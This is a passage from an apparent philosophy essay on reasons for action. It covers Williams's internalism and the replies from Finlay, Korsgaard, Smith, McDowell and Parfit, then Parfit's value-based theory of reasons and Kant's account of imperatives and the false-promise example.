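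4. He must acquire this motive by deliberating correctly. If his family's speeches merely stirred him into enlisting, that would not show that he had a reason to enlist all along.
5. Deliberation starts from the motives that a person already has. If Owen could reach the new motive from these, he had an internal reason from the start. If he could not, there is nothing for him to deliberate from.
6. So Owen has no external reason to enlist, and nobody else has external reasons either.

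An externalist might reply that rational people are generally disposed to do whatever they believe they have reason to do. If Owen came to believe that he had a reason to enlist, this disposition would supply the motive. Williams answers that Owen's new belief has to be true, and the externalist has not said what would make it true. The general disposition cannot make it true, because it leaves open what Owen has reason to do.

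Williams suspects that people who talk like Owen's family often hope that the person cares, deep down. Sometimes they mean little more than that things would be better if he did what they want. But Williams calls it "bluff" if they have given up any claim about what he could come to care about and still imply that he is irrational.

### The cruel husband

Internalism still allows us to criticise people. In a later paper, in a passage Gardner quotes, Williams considers a man who neglects his wife and has no motivation to be concerned about her. We can call him cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, and say that things would be a lot nicer if he were different. Williams said in 1979 that these can all be sensible things to tell someone who lacks a motive we think he should have. But we may not be able to call the man irrational. Williams says of egoists in general that "the trouble with the egoistic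 person is not characteristically irrationality."

The husband is still an awkward case for Williams because we blame him, and blaming someone seems to imply that he had a reason to act differently. Williams accepts this connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), he replies that blame can create the reason it presupposes. Even a man who is indifferent to his wife may want other people to respect him, and their blame then gives him a reason to treat her better.

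This is plausible for a husband who minds what the neighbours think. But it implies that blaming a husband who cares about nobody's opinion is pointless, and most people would blame him at least as much. They would say he deserves blame whether or not it has any effect on him.

### The conflict with morality

Three claims about the husband are each plausible:

- Treating his wife cruelly is wrong, whatever he wants.
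- If it is wrong, he has a reason not to do it.
- He has a reason not to do it only if refraining would serve something he wants.

If kindness would serve none of his desires, at least one of these claims must be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this conflict has motivated much work in ethical theory since the 1940s, and philosophers disagree about which claim to give up.

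Relativists such as Gilbert Harman reject the first claim because they think people's moral duties vary with what those people are like. J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce also reject it. They argue that moral claims presuppose external reasons, that there are none, and that therefore nothing is morally wrong. Philippa Foot gave up the second claim in 1972, so she can say that the husband acts wrongly but may have no reason to stop. Parfit and other externalists keep both claims about morality and give up the third. Finlay (2006) points out in *The Reasons That Matter* that an internalist who thinks moral obligations do not depend on what people want has to side with Foot.

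Finlay proposes a compromise in which the husband does have moral reasons, but they may not matter in the way that reasons connected with his own concerns do. Similarly, the rules of etiquette in a sense give every guest a reason to be polite, but a guest who is rightly trying to offend his hosts can ignore it. We can then still say that the husband has a reason to be kind, though this doesn't give him any more cause to listen to us.

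### Other views called internalism

Philosophers also use "internalism" for the claim that moral judgements motivate: anyone who sincerely judges that an act is wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. This claim is about what happens when people make a judgement, whereas Williams's is about when they have a reason. Darwall named the two kinds judgement internalism and existence internalism, and Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, also treats them as belonging to different debates. If the husband sincerely judged that he ought to be kinder but felt no inclination to be, he would be a counterexample to the claim about judgements but not to Williams's view.

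Internalists about reasons also disagree about the conditions under which a reason must motivate. Hardly anyone thinks people must feel some pull from every reason they have, since they may not know about some of them. Williams asks what would move people if they deliberated soundly from their present motives. Others ask what would move them if they were fully rational, or virtuous. Such a condition can be so undemanding that it rules nothing out. For example, it is trivially true that each of a person's reasons would move her if all of them did.

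### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Williams first claims that it must be *possible* for a person to act for a reason, and his argument depends heavily on what "possible" means. In *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, Finlay (2009) shows that the usual readings of the word all create problems.

Suppose it means that the husband would act for the reason if he were fully rational. Most externalists will then accept the first step but reject the fifth. They can say that he is not fully rational because he lacks any concern for other people, and that a fully rational version of him would not be limited to his present motives. Suppose instead it means that he would act for the reason if he deliberated soundly from his present motives. The fifth step then avoids this objection, but the first becomes the claim that Williams set out to prove. On either reading, the argument needs a premise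 that only an internalist would accept.

Some versions of the argument also assume that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Finlay objects that this is a causal claim that needs evidence, and that nobody has confirmed it. Perhaps the husband could come to believe that his wife's unhappiness is a reason to change, and that belief could itself make him want to.

Finlay thinks that Williams had a better argument in mind, based on the meaning of "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a restaurant that serves onion rings the size of doughnuts. On this interpretation, thinking that the onion rings are a reason for Caroline to go there means thinking that they would explain her going if she deliberated soundly. If nothing in Caroline responds to onion rings, they could not explain her going, so they are not a reason for her. The argument no longer assumes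 that only desires motivate, because any disposition of Caroline's would do. But an externalist can understand the word differently. Perhaps calling the onion rings a reason means that they explain why going would be *good*, which may be true even if Caroline could never be brought to care.

Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, also argues against internalism, by asking what makes deliberation sound. If the answer depends on the person's desires, someone who is keen to follow a hopeless principle deliberates soundly by following it. Lillehammer's example is the principle of acting only on false beliefs, which nobody could apply without having true beliefs about which of their beliefs are false. If the answer does not depend on the person's desires, everyone has reason to deliberate in certain ways, whatever they want. Deliberating is something people do, so these would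 be external reasons for action.

This is a strong objection to the view that no standard of reason is independent of desire. But Williams can avoid it, because its last step is open to doubt. Standards can define sound deliberation without giving everyone a reason to meet them, just as Broome thought that fashion can prescribe trousers without giving anyone a reason to wear them.

Internalism therefore needs better support than Williams's original argument provides, though none of this proves that external reasons exist. More recent arguments have not clearly supplied that support. In *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons*, Brunero examines arguments based on an analogy with reasons for belief, on how people reason with one another, and on the nature of good deliberation, and finds none of them sufficient.

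### Korsgaard and Smith

Christine Korsgaard argued in 1986 that internalism leaves open which reasons people have. She thought that philosophers who doubt whether reason can motivate by itself have usually already assumed that reason gives no guidance about what to aim at. Suppose they are wrong, and reason by itself requires people to respect one another, as Kant believed. If people can be moved by this requirement, then that capacity is part of their motivational set. The husband would have a sound deliberative route to treating his wife better, whether or not he ever took it, and his moral reasons would count as internal.

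Finlay reports that Williams later wrote that he had "no basic disagreement" with Korsgaard on this point. Both accept that *if* pure reason can motivate people to be moral, moral reasons pass the internalist test. But Williams does not accept that it can. In 1979 he denied that we can even define a notion of rationality that is in no way relative to a person's existing motivations. Korsgaard's argument removes an obstacle for Kantians, but they still have to show that reason requires what they say it does.

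Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), tried to reach a similar result while relying less on Kant. Smith argues that you have reason to do what you would want yourself to do if you were fully informed and your desires formed a coherent and unified whole. He asks what this improved version of you would want for you as you are, because you may need to act differently from how it would act. In an example from Gary Watson, a man has just lost a game of squash and is so angry that he might smash his racquet into his opponent's face. A fully rational loser would cross the court and shake hands, but this man has good reason to stay where he is, and his rational self would advise him to.

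Smith then predicted that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, the husband has the same reasons to be kind as everybody else, whatever he wants now. Smith held that if this prediction were false, there would be no normative reasons at all.

Joyce accepts Smith's account of what reasons are but denies the prediction, because he thinks people's final desires depend on the desires they start with. Nothing obvious rules this out. A husband who enjoys his wife's distress might enjoy it more after learning all the facts about it. If his other desires are equally unpleasant, his desires may also fit together very well. To exclude him, Smith needs the premise that sound deliberation eventually removes differences in people's starting desires, and Williams has no reason to grant it. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith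 (2024) now thinks his original account of what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism was wrong, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

### McDowell on changes of heart

McDowell rejects the fourth step of the argument in his reply to Williams, *Might there be external reasons?* (1995). Williams assumes that if Owen or the husband comes to see a reason correctly, he must get there by deliberating. McDowell thinks he might get there by something more like a conversion. His upbringing may have left him unable to see what a virtuous person would see, and he may be unable to correct this by reasoning from his present motives. Elijah Millgram similarly suggests that someone can discover a reason through a new experience, such as an unexpected pleasure, even if nothing in their earlier desires would have led them to it.

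People who change in these ways often say afterwards that they had been blind, but people whose conversions make them worse may say the same. If the Wingraves' speeches turned Owen into an enthusiastic soldier, he too might feel that he now saw clearly. McDowell needs a standard for telling changes that correct a person's view from those that merely alter it, and he finds it in what a virtuous person would care about. Williams would deny that this standard settles what reasons the unconverted person has, because it does not depend on that person's own motives.

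McDowell's reply also offers less help than it seems to in deriving values from rationality. Finlay notes that McDowell is willing to let Williams keep his procedural view of what "rationality" means. If McDowell is right, the husband fails to respond to reasons he has, but he may lack virtue rather than rationality.

### Parfit's charge that Williams changes the subject

Parfit (1997) goes further than any of these critics. He thinks normative reasons do not depend on motivation at all, and he argues in *Reasons and motivation* that all reasons are external. In one version of his hotel example, the canal has frozen and he fails to notice, so he has a reason not to jump that does not motivate him.

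Williams can agree about the ice, since a man who wanted to live and knew about the ice would stay in his room. He and Parfit disagree about someone who knows he will be badly hurt and, after thinking as clearly as possible, still does not mind. Williams holds that this person has no reason not to jump, while Parfit holds that he does, because some aims are worth having whatever a person wants.

In Parfit's view, Williams confuses normative force with motivating force. Parfit (2006), in *Normativity*, makes a parallel complaint about the philosopher Richard Hare. A young guest of Hare's had read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is to express concern about it. Since the guest was concerned about several things, he could hardly claim that nothing mattered. Parfit thinks Hare did not understand one use of the word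 "matters". The guest could have gone on caring about things while believing that nothing was worth caring about. Similarly, a person might find out everything he would want after perfect deliberation and still wonder what he has reason to want.

The charge of confusion is a little unfair to Williams. He denied that the man with the petrol had a reason to drink it, although the man was eager to, so he never equated reasons with whatever moves people. He linked reasons to motivation deliberately, writing in a passage that Sobel quotes that it "must be a mistake simply to separate explanatory and normative reasons". To show that Williams has changed the subject, Parfit needs the premise that some facts count in favour of acts independently of anything that could move the agent. Williams does not accept this premise and complains that externalists never say what it means. Parfit replies that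 the idea of a reason is too basic to define in other terms. This reply is not evasive in itself, since we understand our concepts of time well enough even though we may not be able to define them in other terms either.

Finlay strengthens Williams's complaint with an example. Whenever Annie thinks of horses, the thought makes her want to jump off a cliff. This motivates her but gives her no reason to jump. So even if externalists could show that external reasons can motivate people, they would still have to explain why anyone ought to be guided by them. An internalist can at least say that a person's reasons depend on what she already cares about.

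But another of Finlay's characters, Jill, is a problem for internalism. She has a strong urge to ram the car that has just cut her off. Internalism seems to imply that she has some reason to do it, unless thinking it over would rid her of the urge. Jill may admit to the urge but deny that she has any reason to act on it, and most people would agree with her. This is evidence for Parfit's side, though as Lillehammer observes about arguments of this type, it will not persuade anyone who does not share the intuition.

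## Parfit's view that some aims are worth having and others are not

Jill's urge to ram the other car suggests that some desires give us no reason to act, but anyone who does not share this intuition can reject the example, so Parfit needed more than examples. Over about three decades, he developed an account of what makes an aim worth having and came to believe that desires themselves give us no reasons at all.

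### The critical present-aim theory

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and persons*, attacked the self-interest theory, on which people should make their own lives go best. Chappell, in *Parfit's Ethics*, describes one of the counterexamples, in which a man chooses to die painfully to save several other people. He knows all the facts and is thinking clearly. If he let them die, he would feel no remorse, and the rest of his life would be well worth living. The self-interest theory implies that his choice is irrational, which is very hard to believe.

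Parfit also argued that egoism is unstable. An egoist thinks it irrational to choose a small benefit over a much larger one merely because it comes sooner, but not to choose a small benefit for himself over a much larger one for someone else. He will probably say that timing makes no difference because a toothache next year will hurt just as much as a toothache today. But a stranger's toothache hurts just as much too. And if the egoist can ask why he should make sacrifices for other people, a young man can ask why he should make sacrifices for himself in old age. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, had already put this question to egoists in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874).

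An egoist can answer that the young man will be there to enjoy his pension, whereas a benefit to a stranger does not make up for anything the young man gives up. Sidgwick took this difference between people very seriously. But the egoist is now relying on a claim about why it matters *whose* pain it is, instead of how pain feels, and someone who cares only about the present will not accept that claim. Parfit concluded that we should move to either a more subjective theory or a more impartial one, but the argument does not establish which.

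One alternative is the present-aim theory, which ties a person's reasons to what they want at the time of acting. Parfit distinguished three versions:

- Instrumental: you have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil your present desires.
- Deliberative: you have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires you would have now if you knew the facts and were thinking clearly.
- Critical: you have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil those of your present desires that are not irrational. Some desires may be irrational in themselves, and rationality may also require you to have certain desires.

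The instrumental and deliberative versions are familiar desire-based theories. The critical version is compatible with almost any view of what rationality requires. We could add that rationality requires concern for one's own future, for other people, or for neither. If we added that rationality requires everyone to care most about their own good, the theory would have the same practical implications as the self-interest theory.

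This flexibility makes the critical theory hard to refute, but it also means that the theory does not derive any values from rationality. The values come from the list of required and irrational desires that we add to it, and Parfit still had to explain why a desire belongs on that list.

### Caring about the right things

In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit used the distinction between procedural and substantive rationality to explain his disagreement with Williams. In Williams's example, a man needs medicine but does not care about his health. He may be procedurally rational, but he is not substantively rational if that involves caring about one's own well-being.

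Both sides can therefore agree that the man has a reason to take the medicine only if he would want to if he were informed and rational. Williams takes "rational" to mean procedurally rational, so he concludes that the man has no such reason. An externalist can take it to mean substantively rational and conclude that the man has one.

However, on the externalist's reading, the test no longer explains why the man has a reason. We need to know what the right things to care about are before we can work out what he would want if he cared about them. He would want the medicine because he has a reason to take it, not the other way round. The distinction therefore clarifies the disagreement but does not show who is right.

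### Reasons for having a desire

By the time of *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit thought the disagreement was most deeply about our reasons for wanting things, and only secondarily about our reasons for acting. He classifies reasons for having a desire in two ways. A reason is object-given if it comes from facts about what you want, and state-given if it comes from facts about your wanting it. A reason is intrinsic if the thing wanted, or the wanting, matters for its own sake, and instrumental if it matters for its effects.

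Suppose that a friend is in pain and you want her pain to end. You might have reasons of all four kinds:

| Kind of reason | On a value-based theory | On a desire-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given, intrinsic | The end of her pain would be good in itself | None |
| Object-given, instrumental | It would have good effects: she could enjoy life again | It would have effects that you want |
| State-given, intrinsic | Your wanting it would be good in itself | You want to want it (but Parfit thinks this gives no reason to want it) |
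| State-given, instrumental | Your wanting it would have good effects: your sympathy would comfort her | Your wanting it would have effects that you want |

A desire-based theorist has nothing to put in the first row. On that theory, any reason to want your friend's pain to end would have to come from a desire. It cannot come from your desire for her pain to end, since wanting something is not a reason to want it. It could come from another desire, such as wanting her to be well enough to come on holiday with you, but then the reason would be instrumental.

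Parfit argues that a desire-based theory cannot supply the intrinsic state-given reason either, though this one looks easier to supply because you might want to be a sympathetic person. He says that reasons of this kind are reasons to want to have the desire and to try to acquire it, and wanting to have a desire is not a reason for wanting to have it. A desire-based theory therefore has room only for instrumental reasons.

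The distinction between objects and states also explains why a desire can be useful without being rational. If you knew someone was going to torture you tomorrow, you might be better off wanting to be tortured, since you would then look forward to it. You might therefore have good reason to give yourself this desire if you could. The desire would still be irrational, because nothing about torture makes it worth wanting.

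Parfit does not claim that we can assess every desire in this way. If you like the feel of a cold shower and your brother hates it, neither of you is mistaken. Simple thirst is neither rational nor irrational. But suppose you would rather take a freezing shower next week than a merely cold one, although you expect to hate it more. That preference is about a future experience, and there can be reasons against it.

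When Parfit calls something good or worth achieving, he means that it has other features that give us reasons, not that its goodness is a mysterious extra property that does so. He is inclined to accept this view, which he takes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. For example, a good drug is one that is safe and effective, and we have reason to take it because it is safe and effective. Its being good is not a further reason. Similarly, the painfulness of an ordeal gives us reason to avoid it.

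Desire-based theories still look plausible because people usually have some reason to do what they want. Parfit explains this without supposing that the desires themselves supply the reasons. People mostly want things that are in some way worth having. Getting what we want also often gives us pleasure, and not getting it can be distressing or distracting. As Chappell points out, we can test the two explanations only in cases where fulfilling a desire brings no happiness or other apparent good. One such case is Talia, who counts the blades of grass in her garden without enjoying it. Many people would say that she has no reason to go on counting, which favours Parfit. Hubin would say that she has a reason for as long as she wants to count.

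### Where chains of reasons end

People often want one thing for the sake of another. In an example of Parfit's, someone wants medical treatment in order to recover, wants to recover in order to finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it in order to be famous after death. If she wants posthumous fame for its own sake, the chain ends there. His central argument concerns what happens at the end:

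1. We have an instrumental reason to want something only if we have a reason to want what it is a means to.
2. So every chain of instrumental reasons must end with something that we have reason to want for its own sake.
3. On a desire-based theory, nobody has reason to want anything for its own sake.
4. So on a desire-based theory, there is nothing for the chain to pass on, and nobody has any reasons at all.

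Parfit concludes that desire-based theories are "built on sand" if desires cannot themselves supply reasons. Chappell compares these theories to an irrigation system without water.

Parfit thinks even Hume slipped at this point. Hume describes a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful. The man cannot say why he hates pain, and Hume explains that something must be "desirable on its own account". According to Parfit, Hume should have written "desired", since on Hume's own theory nothing is desirable in the sense of giving us reason to want it. Hume may only have been using "desirable" loosely.

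A desire-based theorist can reply that a stopping point needs no further support. On this view, the artist has a reason to finish her work because she wants to be famous, and she needs no reason to want fame. Something can give us reasons even if we had no reason for it. For example, if you promise on a whim to phone your uncle on Sunday, you have a reason to phone him, even if you had no reason to make the promise. Parfit might answer that the promise gives you a reason only because keeping one's word is worth doing. But this answer again relies on a claim about value that the desire-based theorist does not accept.

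The reply works against the argument as it stands. According to the first premise, reasons to pursue means come from reasons to want ends. Desire-based theorists would reject this because they think these reasons come from wanting the ends, so the argument assumes what it needs to prove. Still, the argument makes clear what their theory involves. If the artist has no reason to want fame, and would have had no less reason to want obscurity, then all her efforts serve an aim with nothing to recommend it except that she has it.

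Parfit gives the example of a smoker who does not care about her later life and would not come to care by thinking carefully about the facts. On a desire-based theory, she has no reason to stop smoking. If she gets lung cancer, the illness will frustrate many strong desires she will have then, but the theory counts only her present desires, and she knows about the future ones without caring about them. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or the Guise of Caring* adds cases like driving fast and having no health insurance. It also raises the natural opposing question of why some part of our future should influence us now if we truly do not care about it.

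One could modify the theory to count future desires as well. Chappell discusses Sobel's principle that someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. On this principle, the smoker has a reason now to protect her lungs, because she will later have reasons to want them healthy. Parfit says that anyone who appeals to future desires in this way has adopted a value-based theory. That doesn't seem to follow, since the reasons still come from desires, though not from present ones. But such a theorist can no longer say, with Williams, that a person's reasons must connect with what could move them now. Chappell adds that even if the smoker now has a reason to *stop smoking*, it doesn't follow that she has any reason to *care* about her later life.

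Parfit suspects that many philosophers resist value-based theories because truths about what is worth achieving seem mysterious and hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world. He replies that most desire-based theorists have the same problem. They agree that you have a reason to jump from a burning building if jumping is the only way to save your life. But the fact that you have this reason is a normative fact, beyond the causal fact that jumping would get you what you want. If there can be normative facts about jumping, he sees no reason why there cannot also be normative facts about wanting to live.

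This is a good reply to desire-based theorists who believe in normative facts. It does not affect those who think that having a reason is just being motivated, or being someone who would be motivated after deliberation. Parfit also rejects their view, but he does not argue against it in this paper. According to a review of *On What Matters* (2011) in The New York Review of Books, he contended that without objective reasons or values nothing can truly matter, however much we care about it.

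### Responding to apparent reasons

So far this is an account of reasons, and the smoker could have a reason to stop without being irrational if she carries on. Parfit connects reasons to rationality through apparent reasons. You have an apparent reason to want or do something if you believe something that, if true, would give you a reason to want or do it. You are rational to the extent that you respond to your reasons or apparent reasons.

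On Parfit's view, an irrational belief can make a desire rational, because the rationality of the desire depends on the content of the belief and not on how well the belief was formed. Suppose a man wants to smoke because he thinks smoking will protect his health. He thinks this because his neighbour smoked until the age of a hundred, which he takes to outweigh all the medical evidence. His belief is irrational, but if it were true he would have a good reason to smoke, so his desire is rational. Now suppose he rationally believes that smoking will damage his health, and wants to smoke for that reason. His desire is then irrational, even though his belief is rational.

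Parfit makes an exception for beliefs about what matters. When a desire depends on a belief about what is worth wanting, the desire is rational only if the belief is rational. If the smoker believed that her later life did not matter, and if that were true, she would have no reason to stop smoking. But Parfit does not think that people can make their desires rational just by believing that they are.

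Scanlon uses "irrational" more narrowly, for people who fail to respond to their *own* judgements about reasons. In this sense, a smoker who sincerely judges that her later life does not matter may not be irrational. Parfit says he and Scanlon do not really disagree, because Scanlon allows that such a person may be open to serious criticism of other kinds. Parfit prefers to use "irrational" for whatever deserves the strongest rational criticism, and he thinks inconsistency often does not deserve it. For example, it is inconsistent to feel slightly relieved that a painful operation is a year away if you believe the delay makes it no better, but this inconsistency hardly matters.

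If, as Parfit concedes, his dispute with Scanlon is about a word, a Humean can also call the smoker rational without settling whether she has a reason to stop. To show that rationality requires her to care about her later life, Parfit still needs his claim that certain facts are reasons regardless of what we want. Desire-based theorists reject that claim.

### How much concern for others reason requires

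Parfit's requirements are modest. He says that all value-based theorists would agree that we have a reason to want to avoid pain and to prefer the less painful of two ordeals. Chappell reports that Parfit similarly claims in *On What Matters* that everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony. Value-based theorists disagree about whether other things, such as knowledge or fame, are worth having for their own sake.

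Some consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, believe that we have most reason to want whatever would be best for everyone, counting each person equally. But on most value-based theories, rationality does not require this impartiality, because people may have stronger reasons to care about themselves and those they love.

Parfit (2004), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, illustrates his view with an earthquake. Slowly collapsing wreckage has trapped you and a stranger called Black, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. If the choice were yours, you could rationally choose to save your leg, because that would be much better for you. You could also rationally choose to save Black's life, because you could regard her well-being as mattering as much as yours, and dying is much worse than losing a leg. But if Black is young and can expect a good life,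 she could not rationally choose to die so that you can keep your leg.

You therefore have a good deal of rational freedom, but there is a limit to how much you can rationally sacrifice. The person in Hume's example, who chooses total ruin to spare a complete stranger some slight unease, would far exceed that limit.

Sidgwick had struggled with the same conflict. He thought it rational to do what is best for oneself and equally rational to do what is best for everyone. There would be no difficulty if the two always coincided, perhaps because God rewarded people for doing their duty, but he could not prove that they did. Where they conflict, he could find nothing in reason to decide between them. He regarded this as a fundamental problem for ethics, but Parfit considers it less serious. He thinks we often have sufficient reason to do either what is impartially best or what is best from our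 own point of view, and can then rationally do either.

Sidgwick and Parfit also differ about extreme cases. Taken strictly, Sidgwick's view implies that you could rationally spare yourself a minute's discomfort rather than save a million lives. Parfit rejected this implication in *On What Matters*. He thought we can compare our own good with other people's, but only roughly, and that a large enough difference determines which we have more reason to promote.

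On Parfit's view, a person who usually puts herself first may be perfectly rational. But she goes wrong if she treats the well-being of strangers as no reason to act, or if she lets a great many of them die to avoid a trivial inconvenience. These demands fall far short of impartiality, but Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who takes no interest in the people she deals with, would not meet them.

### Whether a fact can bind the will

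Korsgaard thinks Parfit looks for reasons in the wrong place. She objects to realism, the view that truths about reasons hold independently of anyone's will. Parfit quotes her objection in *Normativity*. Suppose it is simply a fact that a woman has a reason to do whatever promotes her ends. Korsgaard asks, "Why must she care about that fact?" A realist might say that rationality requires the woman to care. But this is another fact, and Korsgaard can ask why the woman must care about it too. Like Carroll's tortoise, the woman can accept each fact the realist offers and do nothing.

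Korsgaard concludes that only the woman's own will can end the regress. She argues that laws bind us because we give them to ourselves, and that nobody needs a further reason to accept the authority of their own mind.

Parfit replies that the question "Why must she care?" could mean two things. If it means "What guarantees that the woman *will* care?", Korsgaard cannot fault realism for failing to provide a guarantee, because she herself denies that people are always moved by reasons they acknowledge. If it means "What justifies the claim that she *ought* to care?", a realist can answer by pointing to the woman's reasons for having the end.

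Parfit also distinguishes two senses of "must", following Williams. Suppose a woman says she must keep a promise, then gives in to temptation and breaks it. If she meant that morality required her to keep it, what she said may still be true. If she meant that she could not possibly let her friend down, breaking the promise proved her wrong. So being unable to act otherwise is different from being under a requirement. A kleptomaniac may be unable to stop stealing, but this does not give her a reason to steal. If Korsgaard ends the regress with something a person finds irresistible, she has described a psychological fact, not a reason.

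Korsgaard can say that she means more than this, because she thinks a person must also endorse a motive on reflection. Parfit answers that Hitler would probably have endorsed his strongest motives on reflection. Korsgaard agrees that endorsement alone does not make an action right, so she looks to Kant for a further limit on what a person can endorse.

Parfit thinks realists can stop the regress where Korsgaard cannot. You can sensibly ask why you should try to satisfy your desires, but once you know what you have most reason to try to achieve, there is no further question about why you should try to achieve it. You can still ask why suffering is bad, and he admits that realists have found little to say about it. But he regards this as a theoretical question about why something is true, and thinks you can know you have a reason to relieve suffering without answering it.

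This answers Korsgaard's claim that realism would be useless even if it were true, but it also weakens Parfit's own complaint about desire-based theories. If the badness of suffering can be a fundamental truth that needs no explanation, a desire-based theorist can say the same about the claim that desires give us reasons. Parfit can still argue that his fundamental claim is more credible, and the example of the smoker supports this, but he cannot object merely that desire-based theorists leave theirs unexplained.

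Parfit concedes that if there are no irreducibly normative truths, Korsgaard's account may be the best anyone could hope to defend. Even if there are such truths, they bind people only in the sense that those who ignore them are making a mistake. The smoker could read all of Parfit's work, agree that she has a strong reason to stop, and light another cigarette. Parfit would say that she is failing to respond to a reason she knows she has, and that she is less than fully rational, however efficiently she pursues what she does care about.

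## Kant on rational agency and the moral law

On Parfit's view, a person who ignores a reason fails to respond to a fact. Kant hoped to show that the moral law binds people more closely than any such fact, because it comes from their own reason. If he was right, a rational being who acts immorally is at odds with its own will, much as the man on the windowsill of the burning hotel is.

### Acting on principles

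In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant starts from the claim that everything in nature works according to laws. A stone falls according to laws without having an idea of them. A rational being can also act according to its *idea* of a law, that is, on principles. Kant calls this ability a will, and he identifies it with practical reason because getting from a principle to an action takes reasoning.

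A maxim is the principle on which someone actually acts. It normally includes an act and a purpose. Korsgaard's example in *How We Can Be Free* (2024) is exercising in order to be healthy. A maxim differs from a practical law, which is a principle on which every rational being ought to act.

People can do the same thing on different maxims. Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone, even a child, the same price. If the merchant does this only because overcharging would lose him customers, he is honest for the same sort of reason as Gauthier's constrained maximiser. Kant says the merchant's conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth, because he does not act from duty.

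Desires have a smaller role in this account than in Hume's. In another of Kant's examples, a man with gout decides to eat what he likes and suffer for it later. He judges that a pleasure he can have now is worth more than a doubtful hope of health, and he acts on that policy rather than from appetite alone. A Humean can accept this description, since people who want things often adopt policies for getting them. Kantians and Humeans disagree about whether reason supplies any principles of its own or only works out how to satisfy desires.

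### Hypothetical imperatives

Human beings do not always do what reason recommends, so they experience its principles as imperatives, which tell them what they ought to do. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would need no imperatives, because it would always do what reason recommends.

Kant distinguishes two kinds of hypothetical imperative, both of which apply to people because of their ends. Rules of skill are instructions for achieving an end, whether or not the end is good. Kant remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are of equal worth in this respect, since each set serves its purpose perfectly. Counsels of prudence are advice on pursuing one's own happiness. Kant thinks that all human beings have this end by nature, but that nobody can say exactly what would make them happy. Wealth may bring worry and envy, and a long life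 may be miserable. Prudential advice can therefore only be general, such as to be frugal and polite.

Kant thinks it is easy to explain how rules of skill can bind anyone. Whoever wills an end, he says, also wills the necessary means within his power, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He calls this proposition analytic, meaning that willing the means is already part of the idea of willing the end, as being unmarried is part of the idea of a bachelor. Willing an end is more than wishing for it, because someone who wills an end sets out to bring it about, which involves using means. You need geometry, not an analysis of willing, to learn that you must draw two arcs from a line's endpoints to bisect it. But if you know this and fully will to bisect the line, you thereby will to draw the arcs.

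If it is true by definition that whoever wills the end wills the means, then it seems that nobody who wills an end could fail to will the means, just as no bachelor could be married, and the imperative would be pointless. The man in the burning hotel would not be irrational, because he would not be willing to survive, whatever he told us.

Kant's qualification about the influence of reason suggests a solution. By definition, a *fully rational* person who wills the end also wills the means. The man in the hotel is not fully rational, so he can will to survive without willing to jump, but he then falls short of a standard that fully rational people meet. Korsgaard similarly treats taking the means as a standard internal to willing, which an attempt at willing may fail to meet.

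That removes the contradiction but does not explain why the man must meet the standard. As with Broome's example of fashion, we can still ask whether the standard gives anyone a reason to meet it.

### Deriving the universal-law formula

A person can always escape a hypothetical imperative by giving up the end. If you no longer want to bisect a line, you no longer need the compass. Kant thinks that moral commands cannot be escaped this way, so they must be categorical. He also thinks they must apply to every rational being, not only to humans, so he refuses to derive them from human feelings or needs. Before asking whether any categorical imperatives exist, he asks what one would require.

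With a hypothetical imperative, he cannot know this until he knows the end. With a categorical imperative, he thinks he can know it at once. His argument takes up only a few lines:

1. A categorical imperative requires a person's maxims to conform to a law.
2. This law has no conditions, so it does not depend on any end that the person happens to have.
3. Without any such conditions, there is nothing left for maxims to conform to except the universality of law as such.
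4. So there is only one categorical imperative: act only on maxims that you can also will to be universal laws.

Korsgaard offers a way to understand the third step. If insincere promises were wrong only because God forbids them and we ought to obey God, the law against them would apply only to those who are subject to the more basic law of obeying God. An unconditional law cannot depend on another law for its authority. It has to be a law because of its own form, and the form of a law is that it holds for everyone.

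The resulting formula tests maxims, which come from ordinary life. Pendlebury, in *The Will of All in Kant's Groundwork*, gives the example of eating a piece of cake because it looks delicious, when nobody else wants it. You can easily will that everyone in your position should do the same, so you may eat the cake. You do not have to, because passing the test shows only that acting on a maxim is permissible. Duties come from maxims that fail the test. For example, if you may not lie and you have to say something, you must tell the truth.

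### The false promise

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it. His maxim is to borrow money when he needs it and promise to repay it, knowing that he won't.

To test this maxim, the man imagines it as a law of nature, so that everyone who is short of money makes false promises to repay loans. Kant thinks nobody would then believe such promises, and people would laugh at anyone who made one. The man could not get a loan by promising to repay it, so he cannot will that everyone act on his maxim while also willing to get money by a false promise.

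When a man borrows money on a false promise to repay it, his maxim fails Kant's test because his plan works only if other people generally do not act as he does. Kant thinks this is typical of wrongdoing, in which we want the rule to remain in force for everyone else and make an exception for ourselves. The objection does not depend on the consequences of the lie. Kant admits that a false promise is sometimes the prudent choice, and one man's lie will not put an end to lending. His maxim would fail the test even if he were certain to get away with it.

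Another of Kant's examples is a prosperous man who refuses to help people in need. Kant concedes that a world in which nobody helped anyone could exist. But he thinks the man cannot *will* such a world, because he may one day need help and would have left himself no hope of getting it.

This example comes closest to showing that reason requires concern for others, but it is less secure than the example of the false promise. Elsewhere in the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a man who is cold towards other people's suffering, perhaps because he bears his own with great patience and expects or even demands the same of them. Such a man might accept a world in which nobody helps anyone, despite the risk that he will need help himself. Kant can reply that everyone wants to be happy and that nobody can be sure of managing alone. But the result then depends on what people want and need, not only on the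 form of law.

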